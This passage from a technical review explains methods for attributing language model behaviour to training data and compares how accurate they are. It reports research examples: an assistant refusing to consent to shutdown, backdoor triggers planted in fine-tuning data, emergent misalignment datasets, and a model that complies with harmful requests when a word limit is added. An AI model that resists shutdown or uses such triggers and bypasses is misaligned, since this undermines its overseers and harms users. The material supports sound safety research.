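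Even with unlimited computing power, the inverse might not exist. A large network can usually fit its training data in many ways, so the parameters can move in some directions without changing the loss. The curvature in those directions is zero, and inverting $H$ would require dividing by it. Developers also stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, so the gradient is not zero, although the derivation assumes it is, and the curvature in some directions may be negative. Researchers usually replace $H$ with the Gauss–Newton Hessian $G$, a related matrix whose curvature is never negative, and then add a small constant $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction, which they call damping. The inverse becomes $(G+\lambda I)^{-1}$, where $I$ is the identity matrix.

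Damping changes what the formula estimates. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, explain that the damped formula estimates what would happen if someone adjusted the finished model to fit example $k$ slightly better while keeping its outputs and parameters close to what they were. This can differ a good deal from the effect of retraining without the example. Grosse and colleagues checked their calculations only against the effect of adjusting the finished model.

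### Approximating the Hessian

The formula needs only the product of the inverse Hessian and the query gradient, not the full inverse. This product is the same for every training example, so it has to be calculated only once per query. Koh and Liang approximated it iteratively. Each step takes at least as much computation as a gradient, and an accurate answer can take thousands of steps. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) develops a newer iterative method, ASTRA.

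The simplest alternative is gradient similarity, which leaves out the Hessian and multiplies the two gradients directly. It therefore ignores that the model's parameters move more easily in some directions than in others.

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, improve on plain similarity with a method called TrackStar. It processes each gradient in four steps:

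1. It divides each entry by that parameter's typical gradient size, which the training software has already recorded. Otherwise a few parameters with very large gradients would dominate every score.
2. It compresses the gradient, which has billions of entries, to 65,536 numbers by random projection. Random projection roughly preserves the similarities between gradients.
3. It corrects for curvature using a small approximate Hessian built from the compressed gradients. This matrix includes gradients from the queries themselves, which reduces the weight of whatever all the queries share, such as a common question template.
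4. It rescales the result to length one, so that examples with unusually large gradients do not appear at the top for every query.

The score is then the similarity of the two processed gradients. Researchers can store the compressed gradients and reuse them for any later query. Chang and colleagues used the method to search all 160 billion tokens used to pretrain a model with 8 billion parameters. Because the last processing step gives every gradient the same length, the score ranks examples but no longer estimates how much the behavior would change.

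K-FAC (Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature) keeps more of the Hessian's structure. It treats the layers of the network as independent, so each layer has its own, smaller Hessian. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its Hessian still has a trillion entries. The gradient for each weight is the product of an input to the layer and a signal at its output. K-FAC assumes that these inputs and signals vary independently, which lets it build the layer's Hessian from two matrices of a million entries each. It can then invert the layer's Hessian by inverting those two matrices.

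EK-FAC, the eigenvalue-corrected version, keeps the directions that K-FAC finds but remeasures the curvature along each one from data. Damping then only requires adding $\lambda$ to each measured curvature. Grosse and colleagues found that EK-FAC was about as accurate as the iterative method and far faster.

Researchers can also run the calculation in reverse. When the behavior is measured as a loss, swapping the query and the training example leaves the formula's result unchanged. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, therefore train one copy of a model toward its own output and another away from it. They compare the two copies' losses on each training text. This avoids computing a gradient for every training text, but their score uses only the size of the difference, so it does not show whether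 a text encouraged or discouraged the output.

### Influential passages in a 52-billion-parameter model

Before 2023, no one had applied influence functions to models with more than about 300 million parameters. Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC to apply them to language models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. One of their queries was a conversation in which an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down and said it would "prefer to continue existing and learning".

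For the smallest model, the most influential passages shared phrases such as "continue existing" with the query but were otherwise unrelated, including one about Anglican bishops after the American Revolution. For the largest model, the top passage was a scene from a novel in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, asks its crew to stay. The next was about a man close to dying of thirst in a desert. Other queries showed the same shift from shared wording to shared themes, and influence across languages was also stronger in larger models.

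The evidence is too weak to conclude that the assistant learned to resist shutdown from Hal. Grosse and colleagues could search only part of the pretraining data, and they calculated influence for the pretrained model, although the assistant in the conversation had been fine-tuned. They also found that influence was spread over many passages, though a small share of the data accounted for most of it. According to Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), the influence of any single passage was far smaller than the information in a typical sentence. Nobody removed the Hal scene and retrained the model, and doing so would probably have changed very little.

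A harder result to explain was that a passage had a significant influence only if the words related to the prompt came before those related to the answer. When the researchers reversed the order, the influence fell almost to zero, though the passage contained the same facts.

Later methods address limits of this work. TrackStar makes searching a whole corpus practical, and others account for the training process instead of using only the finished model.

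### Following the training run

Influence functions use the final parameters and contain no information about when the model saw an example. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, introduced TracIn, which follows the training run. If a training step uses example $k$ with step size $\eta_t$, the loss on the query $q$ changes by approximately

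$$\ell_q(\theta_{t+1})-\ell_q(\theta_t)\approx-\eta_t\,\nabla\ell_q(\theta_t)\cdot\nabla\ell_k(\theta_t).$$

TracIn adds up these changes, with the sign reversed, over every step that used the example. Computing gradients at every step would take too long, so the practical version uses a few checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that this shortcut may make the estimates less accurate. The theory behind TracIn also assumes that the model trains on one example at a time, which *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls unrealistic because training that way would be far too slow.

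A more basic difference is that TracIn attributes changes in loss during the actual run to training examples, and does not estimate what would have happened without them. This matters in cases of preemption, where documents in set A teach a trait that set B would otherwise have taught later. TracIn attributes the trait to A because the loss fell during training on A, but the finished model would still have the trait if A were removed. This result helps reconstruct how the model learned the trait, but would mislead someone trying to remove it.

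To estimate the effect of removing an example, a method must also track how later training alters the resulting change in the parameters. Suppose giving an example more weight displaces the parameters slightly at one step. Each later step multiplies that displacement by $I-\eta H$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $H$ is now the Hessian at that step. The displacement therefore shrinks quickly in directions of high curvature and slowly in flat ones. With a step size of 0.1, about 90% of the displacement remains after a hundred steps in a direction where the curvature is 0.01, and almost none remains where it is 1.

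Unrolling, which follows every training step in this way, does not require the model to have reached a minimum, but it needs the intermediate states of the whole run. In *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) wrote that they knew of no exact unrolling on a model with more than 300,000 parameters. Their method, SOURCE, divides training into a few segments and treats the average gradient and Hessian as constant within each. It therefore needs only a few checkpoints (six in their experiments), and its compute is that of an EK-FAC influence function multiplied by the number of checkpoints. With a single segment, SOURCE reduces approximately to the ordinary damped influence function.

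SOURCE's segments can match the stages of training, so it is better suited than a standard influence function to testing whether a trait came from pretraining or fine-tuning. A standard influence function treats all the data as one set and assumes that the final model is optimal on all of it. A fine-tuned model may have partly forgotten its pretraining data, which makes that assumption doubtful. However, the largest model in the SOURCE experiments had only 120 million parameters.

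In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) showed how to compute the derivative exactly for larger models. They fix every random choice in training, so that the same data weights always produce the same model. An algorithm then works backward through the training run, restoring the model's state at each step and adding up the effect of each example's weight. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025), which introduced the algorithm, applied it to models with up to 2 billion parameters.

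To test MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned the language model Gemma-2B repeatedly, leaving out a different random 1% of the data each time. MAGIC's predictions of the resulting losses had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the true losses, while EK-FAC and another earlier method, TRAK, did no better than chance. MAGIC's predictions became less accurate as the share of data removed grew toward 20%, as expected of a linear estimate. The result applies to only one training run, so Ilyas and Engstrom would average over several runs to learn what the data does in general. Some training procedures also need changes before small adjustments to the data have predictable effects.

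Each query takes three to five times as much compute as training the model, so a thousand queries would take as much as three to five thousand training runs. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduce the compute needed in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*. One backward pass can measure a weighted combination of many queries, and a few well-chosen combinations are enough to estimate each query's scores separately. They tested this method on a language model with 92 million parameters.

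### Learning the effects from many retrained models

Another approach, described in *Datamodels* (2022), is to train many models on random subsets of the data and record each model's output on a query. A linear regression then predicts the output from which examples were in the subset, and each example's coefficient estimates its effect. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the predictions for new subsets almost perfectly matched the average output of 100 models trained on each subset.

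Because the subsets leave out much of the data at once, this method can detect some redundancy. For the two sufficient sets, a regression on the four possible training runs gives each set a coefficient of 25 points. It correctly predicts that removing both would lower the trait by 50 points, but wrongly predicts that removing one would lower it by 25. With a thousand interchangeable documents, nearly every random half of the data would contain some of them, so the coefficients would again be close to zero.

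The drawback is the number of training runs. *TRAK* (2023) avoids most of them by treating the network as a linear function of its parameters near their trained values. It compresses the gradients by random projection, corrects them with a small approximate Hessian, and can average the scores over several trained models. TRAK is therefore close to an influence function in practice, and it also relies on a linear approximation.

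### Sampling nearby models

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, replace the single finished model with a collection of similar ones. Starting from the trained parameters, they take training steps with random noise added, and a penalty keeps the parameters from drifting too far. At each sampled point they record the losses on the training examples and the value of the behavior. The influence of an example is the negative covariance between the two:

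$$\mathrm{BIF}_k=-\mathrm{Cov}\left(\ell_k(\theta),B(\theta)\right).$$

If the behavior tends to be stronger in nearby models with a lower loss on example $k$, then more weight on that example should strengthen the behavior. For the average of 1, 2, 3 and 6, an exact calculation without the penalty gives a covariance of −0.75 between the loss on the 6 and the fitted mean, so the predicted effect of removing the 6 is again −0.75.

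The two methods can differ in a neural network, where the covariance also reflects changes in curvature that the Hessian at a single point does not capture. The covariance method does not require inverting a matrix, so directions with zero curvature are not a problem. It can also score every pair of tokens at once. In a model with 2.8 billion parameters, it linked "She" to the French "elle" and "3" to "three". However, sampling the nearby models properly is hard, and the results depend on how far the samples may drift. In a conference presentation of the work, Kreer and colleagues (2026) listed among its limits a model size of about 3 billion parameters and a dataset of 50 million tokens.

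### What each method assumes and costs

| Method | Main assumption | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function with EK-FAC | The model stays close to its final state, and its layers are independent | One fit of the curvature, then a gradient for each training example |
| TrackStar | Compressed gradients keep the information that matters | One stored gradient for each training example |
| TracIn | The effects of separate steps add up | Gradients at several checkpoints |
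| SOURCE | Gradients and curvature are steady within each segment | The EK-FAC cost for each checkpoint |
| MAGIC | Training responds smoothly to the data and is exactly repeatable | Three to five training runs for each query |
| Datamodels | The effects of examples add up | Many training runs on random subsets |
| TRAK | The network is nearly linear close to its trained parameters | Stored gradients from one or more trained models |
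| Bayesian influence function | The samples represent nearby models well | A pass over all the data for each sampled model |

For a small fine-tuning dataset and a few queries, MAGIC is probably the best choice, since it needs a manageable amount of compute and its predictions closely match the results of retraining. On a pretraining corpus, a single MAGIC query would take as much compute as several pretraining runs. TrackStar needs much less, but even the 160 billion tokens that Chang and colleagues searched are less than 3% of the text used to pretrain Olmo 3.

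## How accurate are influence estimates?

Two attribution methods applied to the same model often rank its training examples differently. If both methods estimate the same quantity, at least one estimates it poorly, which is approximation error. If they estimate different quantities, both rankings can be correct. Li and colleagues call this difference in quantities specification mismatch. A better approximation of the Hessian reduces approximation error but not specification mismatch.

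### Exact rankings that disagree

To isolate the mismatch, Li and colleagues trained a logistic regression classifier on 20,000 small images of clothing. This model is simple enough for nearly exact calculation because its loss has a single minimum, which they could find precisely both before and after changing the data. For each test image, they ranked 1,000 training images by influence. They then changed the behavior measure, the intervention or the training process and ranked the images again.

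They compared rankings with Kendall's $\tau$. If two rankings put $C$ pairs of examples in the same order and $D$ pairs in opposite orders, then

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{C+D}.$$

Identical rankings have a $\tau$ of 1, and unrelated ones have a $\tau$ of about 0. A value of 0.4 means the rankings put 70% of pairs in the same order.

| Choice changed | Rankings compared | $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior | Loss, and lead of the right answer over its strongest rival | 0.75 |
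| Behavior | Loss, and raw score of the right answer | 0.41 |
| Intervention | Removing an example, and giving it a tiny extra weight | 0.98 |
| Intervention | Removing an example, and giving it a large extra weight | 0.77 |
| Process | One training step, and five training steps | 0.96 |
| Process | One training step, and re-optimization | 0.04 |

A logit is the score a model gives an answer before it converts the scores of all the answers into probabilities. A training example can raise the right answer's logit but raise a wrong answer's logit even more, which makes the right answer less probable. Ranking training examples by their effect on the logit can therefore give a very different order from ranking them by their effect on the loss. Measures that always rise and fall together, such as an answer's probability and its logarithm, give the same ranking when the effects are measured exactly.

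The last row shows the size of the mismatch between gradient similarity and influence functions described earlier. "Re-optimization" here means the response calculated from the exact inverse Hessian, with slight damping, rather than measured by re-optimizing a model. Gradient similarity is therefore a poor substitute for an influence function even under ideal conditions. The two methods agreed somewhat better about the most influential examples. 38% of the examples in one method's top 5% were also in the other's, compared with 5% expected by chance.

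The choice of behavior measure matters in language models too. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 5,000 science questions with explanations. They gave 500 examples a wrong answer and another 500 an explanation copied from an unrelated question. They then scored how well each method ranked one kind of corrupted example above everything else, on a scale where 1 is perfect and random ordering gets about 0.10. Methods that used the answer's logit, or its lead over the highest competing logit, scored 0.64 to 0.94 at finding the wrong answers. The same methods scored 0.11 to 0.13 when they used the loss on the explanation. The explanation loss worked better for finding the copied explanations, where gradient similarity scored 0.60 with that loss and 0.24 with the answer's lead.

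In a second experiment, 500 of the 5,000 training examples were planted to teach the model to answer wrongly when a prompt contained a particular combination of phrases. TracIn, which adds up gradient similarities over several checkpoints, scored 0.87 at finding these examples when it used the answer's logit, but 0.48 when it used the loss on the whole response. Retraining without the 500 examples that TracIn ranked highest using the logit reduced the trigger's success rate from 81% to 5%, as low as retraining without the planted examples. Removing the top choices of three other methods, including TRAK, hardly changed the success rate. Attribution can therefore work very well when a behavior has one concentrated source, but here it depended on choosing the right method and measure.

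### Training that stops short of a minimum

Li and colleagues repeated the comparisons on a small neural network, where the ranking for removing an example was unrelated to the ranking for giving it extra weight ($\tau$ between −0.05 and 0.06). The two changes should have opposite effects, but the signs of the results suggest that both moved the behavior in the same direction in about nine cases out of ten. This is probably because the network, unlike the clothing classifier, had not reached a minimum, so re-optimizing it changed the behavior more than the example did.

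This illustrates an older objection to influence functions, that their derivation assumes training has reached a minimum. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) credit Juhan Bae and colleagues (2022) with showing that the usual fixes, such as damping, move the formula's estimates away from the effect of leave-one-out retraining.

A simple case shows how large the difference can be. Suppose that leaving out an example adds a constant push of 1 to a parameter at every training step, with a step size of 0.1. If the loss has curvature $h$ in that direction, then after 100 steps the parameter has moved by

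$$\frac{1-(1-0.1h)^{100}}{h}.$$

The undamped formula gives $1/h$, the distance the parameter would move if training continued forever. When $h$ is 1, the formula's result and the actual movement are both about 1. When $h$ is 0.01, the parameter moves by 9.5, but the formula gives 100. Adding damping of 0.1 gives $1/(0.01+0.1)$, or 9.1, which is close to the actual 9.5.

Damping can improve an influence estimate, as long as its size suits the length of training. But retraining a neural network from the start may lead to a different solution, which a formula cannot predict if it uses only the loss near one trained model's parameters.

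### Noise from random seeds

Leave-one-out retraining is also a noisy standard for judging estimates. Two runs on identical data end with slightly different losses, and the effect of one example is usually much smaller than that difference. Suppose the effect is a hundredth of the standard deviation between runs. The difference in average loss between $n$ runs with the example and $n$ without it has a standard error of $\sqrt{2/n}$ standard deviations. It would take 20,000 runs of each kind just to make that error as small as the effect.

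Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, reduced this noise by pairing the runs. They used GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, and a training set of 1,024 Wikipedia passages. For each of 50 seeds, they trained one model on all the passages and 50 models that each lacked one randomly chosen passage, for a total of 2,550 training runs. The 51 models for each seed started from the same parameters and saw the data in the same order. The behavior they measured was the loss on 487 test passages. They averaged the effect of removing each passage over the seeds and compared it with influence scores.

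LoRIF, a method for storing compressed gradients in less space, had an average rank correlation of 0.40 with the measured effects, compared with 0.36 for LoGRA, the method it builds on. If scores and effects are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.40 means that about 64% of pairs are in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing.

Some noise remains after averaging over 50 seeds, and it lowers these correlations, so the influence scores may be somewhat more accurate than they appear. But the researchers also averaged the influence scores over 50 trained models. An auditor normally has only one model, so their estimates would probably be less accurate.

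Estimates for groups of examples look more useful. Li, Le and colleagues ranked all 232,585 training passages by estimated influence on each of ten test passages, then removed passages from either end of the ranking and retrained. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. Removing the top 10% raised perplexity on the test passages by 7.9, while removing the bottom 10% lowered it by 2.7. They did not test removing passages at random, but a smaller training set alone could not explain changes in opposite directions. Removing the 128 highest-ranked passages, about 0.06% of the data, raised perplexity by 0.9.

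### Two cheaper tests

Few researchers can afford thousands of retrained models, so they mostly check attribution methods in other ways. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) measures how well a method predicts the results of training on random subsets of the data. For each subset $S_m$, researchers retrain the model and record its output $y_m$ on a query. The method's prediction is the sum of its scores for the examples in the subset. The LDS is the rank correlation between the two:

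$$\mathrm{LDS}=\rho\left(y_m,\ \sum_{k\in S_m}\hat I_k\right).$$

Here $\hat I_k$ is the estimated influence of example $k$, with a positive sign if the example raises the output.

Li, Le and colleagues trained five models on each of 100 random halves of the full training set and averaged the results for each half. EK-FAC scored 0.39, LoRIF up to 0.34, and LoGRA up to 0.31, while gradient similarity without correction for curvature scored 0.06. EK-FAC took 20 hours to process 487 queries, compared with about five minutes for LoRIF at its most accurate setting.

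Like datamodels, the LDS mostly fails to detect redundancy, because a trait taught by many interchangeable documents varies little between models trained on different random halves of the data. A method can also get a fair LDS when the ten examples it ranks highest, which are the ones an auditor will read, are the wrong ones, because the prediction adds up scores for thousands of examples.

The tail-patch test needs no retraining. Researchers take the examples that a method ranks highest for a query, train the finished model on them for one more step, and measure how much the probability of the queried reply rises. On a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, LoRIF scored 0.99%, compared with 0.55% for LoGRA and 0.14% for a method that compares activations. On GPT-2 small, methods with a higher LDS also tended to have a higher tail-patch score. Li, Le and colleagues conclude that the tail-patch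 test can replace the LDS for large models, though they could check this only on GPT-2 small.

The tail-patch test measures the effect of seeing an example again, which can differ greatly from the effect of never having seen it. A paraphrase of the reply would score well even if the model had learned the reply from other documents, while the document that did teach it might score badly if the model has already learned that document thoroughly. The test also favors methods that predict the effect of a single training step, and the clothing experiment showed that this ranking may have little to do with re-optimization.

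### Searching for a known source

Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence functions on behaviors whose source they had first confirmed by retraining. They chose a property, such as the correct use of "himself" and "herself", and split the training corpus into sentences with and without it. They trained one model on the whole corpus and a second only on the sentences without the property. If the first model preferred a correct sentence to an incorrect one and the second did not, they took this as evidence that the first had learned the preference from the removed sentences. They then checked whether influence functions ranked those sentences highly.

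The researchers trained models with the GPT-2 architecture on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. To keep the search manageable, they ranked a sample of 5 million sentences. They ranked each one by its influence on the correct sentence minus its influence on the incorrect one, so that any influence shared by both would cancel out. The table gives results for the largest training set. The last four columns show the percentage of the ten highest-ranked sentences that had the property.

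| Grammatical pattern | Accuracy with full and filtered corpus | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC | Keyword search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The boy hurt *himself*, not *herself* | 75.0%, 49.9% | 11.9 | 20.1 | 30.3 | 100 |
| *Anymore* and similar words only after a negation or in a question | 86.0%, 54.0% | 34.5 | 45.2 | 50.9 | Below K-FAC |
| There are *few* cars, not *all* cars | 98.1%, 91.3% | 76.7 | 77.8 | 85.5 | Below K-FAC |
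| *Which girls ran?*, not *Which ran girls?* | 58.7%, 44.5% | 37.1 | 15.4 | 50.4 | Similar to K-FAC |

K-FAC was the most accurate influence method for all four patterns. But keyword search, which ranks texts by the words they share with a query, found the "himself" sentences perfectly, while K-FAC found 30% of them. The amount of training data made little difference to most patterns, but for "himself" and "herself", influence functions did better on models trained on less text.

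The influence functions may have been right despite the low figures. Many of the other sentences they ranked highly were relevant, though less directly. "The boy hurt his knee", for example, can help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". Retraining showed that the removed sentences mattered as a group, but some sentences outside the group may have mattered more than many inside it. The filters that defined the groups also made mistakes. For questions such as "Which girls ran?", about 38% of the sentences the filter picked lacked the pattern, and it missed about the same share of the sentences that had it.

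The results for facts were weaker. Sindlinger and colleagues tested facts that link two names, such as the capital of Poland, using only those whose names appeared together in at least ten training sentences. For each fact, they removed the sentences that mentioned both names, and for less common names also those that mentioned one. In a model trained on Wikipedia, this lowered the share of facts the model knew by only 3.2 percentage points, from 20.5% to 17.3%. For the facts that disappeared, at most 26% of the ten sentences each method ranked highest contained both names, compared with 35% for a model trained on other public-domain and openly licensed text. TrackStar did best, with K-FAC close behind, and both beat keyword search.

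With K-FAC, 66% of the highest-ranked sentences for the Wikipedia model mentioned only one of the names. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." These ranked highly because the method scales every gradient to the same length, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

With only one training run per condition, it is hard to tell which changes the filtering caused. The filtered Wikipedia model failed to recall 261 facts that the full model recalled, but it also recalled 158 that the full model did not. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that removing a name can help the model answer other questions by eliminating a wrong answer. Chance differences between the runs may also explain many of the changes. If so, some of the 261 facts did not depend on the removed sentences, and no attribution method should be expected to trace them to those sentences.

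### Look-alikes and simpler methods

Keyword search does well when the source of a behavior shares words with it. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) removed some of this advantage in *DATE-LM*, a set of standard tests for attribution methods, by replacing names in the training data. For instance, they wrote "Google" where a true statement had "Microsoft". For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, keyword search then found 31% of the relevant examples in its top 50, while comparing gradients and comparing the model's activations each found 63%. Comparing activations takes less compute than comparing gradients.

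In another test, the researchers hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless conversations, then made the search harder by adding safe look-alikes, such as refusals of harmful requests. On the same model, the score for comparing activations fell from 0.99 to 0.59. LESS, a method based on gradients, fell from 0.63 to 0.37. WildGuard, a model trained to recognize harmful text, hardly changed (0.83 to 0.82). Attribution methods seem to respond more to the subject and style of a text than to whether the assistant in it behaves well. This is a serious weakness for research on values, because a document criticizing flattery may resemble an example of flattery.

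Jiao and colleagues found no method that was best at everything. Gradient similarity was no better than keyword search at choosing pretraining data for a partly trained billion-parameter model, though it used 11 times as much compute. A simple classifier for educational text did slightly better than either.

Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on five tasks and seven fine-tuned models. The methods fall into four families, based on gradients, the model's internal states, text embeddings from a separate model, and shared words. Scores agreed moderately within a family but little across families. Agreement across families varied by task but was similar across models.

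Schoenegger and Roth think methods from different families may perform similarly in practice because they often agree on which of two documents matters more, even when their full rankings differ. They conclude that each family captures a different notion of influence. Their comparison does not establish which notion best predicts the effect of retraining, and methods that agree may share the same error.

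### What a high score supports

A high score means that a small change in the weight of an example is estimated to affect the chosen measure more than the same change to most other examples. That is a good reason to read the example and include it in a removal experiment, but it is weak evidence that the model learned the behavior from that example, and even weaker evidence that the behavior would disappear without it. A low score does not rule out a document as a source of the behavior, because documents that are redundant or that the model has learned thoroughly can score near zero.

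Auditors should choose the query as carefully as the method. To trace flattery, an auditor could write two replies that differ only in whether they flatter the user, then rank documents by the difference in their influence on the two replies. For "himself" and for words like "anymore", Sindlinger and colleagues could not find the source using influence on the correct sentence alone. The auditor should also add documents that discuss flattery without encouraging it and check that they rank lower. If keyword search returns the same documents, the influence calculation has added little. However high the scores are, removing the top-ranked documents must still change the behavior more than removing random ones.

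## Can an unwanted trait be traced to particular training examples?

A trait such as flattery shows up in thousands of different replies, but an influence function estimates how much each training example affects a single number. If that number is the loss on one reply, the top-ranked examples may share the reply's vocabulary but have little to do with the trait.

In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on a mix of neutral and extremist opinions and asked it how to take revenge on someone. The model recommended buying a weapon and also mentioned identity verification and privacy. An ordinary influence function linked this reply mostly to training examples about generic subjects, such as legal terms, tax relief and food.

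### Replacing the reply with a concept

Kowal and colleagues measure influence on a direction in the model's activations instead. Earlier research had found directions along which activations shift when a model behaves in an "evil" or sycophantic way. Let $v$ be such a direction and $a(x;\theta)$ the activations at one layer when the model processes text $x$. The behavior measure is then how strongly the concept is active:

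$$B(\theta)=v\cdot a(x;\theta).$$

The method, called Concept Influence, has four steps:

1. Collect the fine-tuned model's replies to a set of test questions, and have a judge model score each reply for the trait.
2. Keep the few replies with the highest scores.
3. Compute the gradient of $B$ on each of these replies and average the results.
4. Put this average into the influence formula, $I_k=-\nabla B^\top H^{-1}\nabla\ell_k$, for every training example $k$.

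The formula differs from an ordinary influence function only in the query gradient. The replies still matter, but their incidental words matter less because the formula no longer measures what made those exact words likely. For the revenge reply, the top subjects became historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime. But the scores can be only as good as the direction $v$. If $v$ partly represents a harsh tone, harsh but harmless examples will also rank highly.

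### How a probe approximates the formula

Concept Influence takes as long to compute as an ordinary influence function, but simplifying it leads to much cheaper scores. Let $g_k$ be the gradient of the loss on example $k$ with respect to the activations, and let the matrix $J$ describe how the activations change as the parameters change. By the chain rule, $\nabla B=J_x^\top v$ and $\nabla\ell_k=J_k^\top g_k$. Replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix gives

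$$I_k\approx-v^\top J_xJ_k^\top g_k.$$

Replacing $J_xJ_k^\top$ with the identity as well leaves $-v\cdot g_k$. The vector $-g_k$ points in the direction in which the activations would have to move to lower the loss on the example. Kowal and colleagues approximate it by comparing the activations for the training reply $y_k$ with those for the reply $y'_k$ that the model would have written itself:

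$$I_k\approx v\cdot\left[a(x_k,y_k)-a(x_k,y'_k)\right].$$

This score is the projection difference. Dropping the second term gives the vector filter, $v\cdot a(x_k,y_k)$, which applies a probe to the training example.

Subtracting the score of the model's own reply can change the ranking. Suppose two training replies score 5 and 3 along the "evil" direction, while the model's own replies to the same prompts would score 5 and 0. The vector filter ranks the first example higher, although the model already writes replies like it. The projection differences are 0 and 3, so the second example ranks higher by that measure.

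Kowal and colleagues call these scores first-order approximations, but each step in deriving them discards a good deal. In the clothing experiment, omitting the Hessian alone made two rankings almost unrelated. The derivation shows what the low-compute scores omit, but finding out whether those omissions matter requires retraining.

For 1,000 training examples, Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds and an ordinary influence function took 1,161. The projection difference took 142 seconds, about 8 times faster, and the vector filter took 57, about 20 times faster.

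### Some example always ranks first

Even when a behavior has no particular source, the top-ranked example can score far above average by chance. If the scores of 100,000 examples were just normally distributed noise, the highest would typically be more than four standard deviations above the mean.

Reading the top-ranked examples doesn't solve the problem, because people can find a theme in almost any selection and tend to find the one they expected. Chang and colleagues found that, even for facts, the documents that state the fact are often not the ones that most affect the model's answer. A top-ranked list therefore doesn't explain a trait until it passes the removal test described earlier.

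### Removing the top-ranked examples

Kowal and colleagues retrained models on four datasets that cause emergent misalignment. Each dataset contained extremist opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code or wrong answers to school mathematics problems, and half of its examples were harmless. A judge scored each model from 0 to 100 for "evil".

Removing the highest-ranked examples substantially lowered the trait score in every case, and Concept Influence worked better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. Training only on the top-ranked 10 to 20% of examples could make a model worse than training on all of them. For insecure code, the trait score was about 1 after training on the full mix and roughly ten times as high after training on the top-ranked examples. The ranking methods that took little compute did well when the training data resembled the test questions,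 as the medical advice did. On the mathematics mistakes, the vector filter sometimes failed completely.

These datasets make the task easier, because half the examples are harmless and any method that can recognize bad text will remove the right ones. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) removed this advantage by using only bad examples. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on 5,900 pieces of wrong or unsafe advice about careers, and did the same for cars and education.

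They also handled the problem of the single reply differently. They sampled ten replies to each of 44 test questions and weighted each reply's gradient by how far its alignment score was from the average for that question. Aligned and misaligned replies therefore count in opposite directions, which cancels out what they have in common, such as being in English or giving advice. They then retrained the model 12 times for each way of filtering the data, with these results for career advice:

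| Examples removed | Misaligned replies |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| Random 20% | About 45% |
| Most influential 20% | About 40% |
| Least influential 20% | Almost 55% |
| 20% rated least harmful by WildGuard | About 47% |

Removing the 20% of training examples that the harmful-text classifier WildGuard rated most harmful made no significant difference. The influence scores therefore contained information that a general harm rating did not.

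Removing the most influential examples produced only a five-point drop because the examples are highly redundant. A random 5% of the data produced about as much misalignment as the full dataset, so removing 20% still leaves far more than enough to cause it. Training on small subsets shows the differences between examples more clearly. One selection of 5% led to misalignment rates of up to 60%, and another to only 20%. When Paulo and colleagues divided the data into tenths by influence, the top tenth produced a rate about 20 points higher than a random tenth, and the bottom tenth about 20 points lower.

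The study did not establish what makes an example influential. A judge model rated the advice for wrongness, potential harm, subtlety, overconfidence and the vulnerability of the user. Influential examples tended to be more overconfident and more clearly wrong, but these correlations were only moderate, and choosing examples by the ratings changed misalignment less than choosing them by influence. Some examples may be more influential partly because they teach the narrow task better. After training on only the least influential fifth of the examples, the model gave bad advice in the original subject just under 80% of the time, compared with about 95% after training on all the data.

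The most influential examples also differed from model to model. Paulo and colleagues repeated the experiment on ten other models from the Qwen and Llama families. When the scores came from the same model, removing the top fifth of examples always left it less misaligned than removing the bottom fifth. Scores from other models worked less well on Olmo. For the advice about cars, scores from most pairs of models correlated at 0.3 to 0.6, and for the other two subjects some correlations were negative. Scores from two training runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. An auditor therefore cannot assume that the examples responsible for a trait in one model are responsible for it in another.

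### A harmful behavior that nobody planted

In all these experiments, the researchers had added the bad examples to the training data themselves. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) examines a behavior that arose by accident in OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. After supervised fine-tuning, the 7-billion-parameter model refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. After DPO, the next stage, it still refused the plain request but complied 95% of the time when the prompt included "(no more than 50 words)". Adding formatting instructions to other harmful requests had a similar effect.

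Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally, searched for the cause among the 378,000 preference pairs used for DPO. Its researchers found 150 prompts that the earlier, fine-tuned model refused and that the DPO model complied with only when they included a formatting instruction. For each prompt, they ran both models' replies through the fine-tuned model and subtracted its average activations for the refusal from those for the harmful reply. They then averaged the 150 differences into a single direction, $v$.

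They treated the training pairs in the same way, subtracting the activations for the rejected response from those for the accepted one. The score of a pair is the cosine similarity between its difference $d_k$ and $v$,

$$\frac{d_k\cdot v}{\lVert d_k\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

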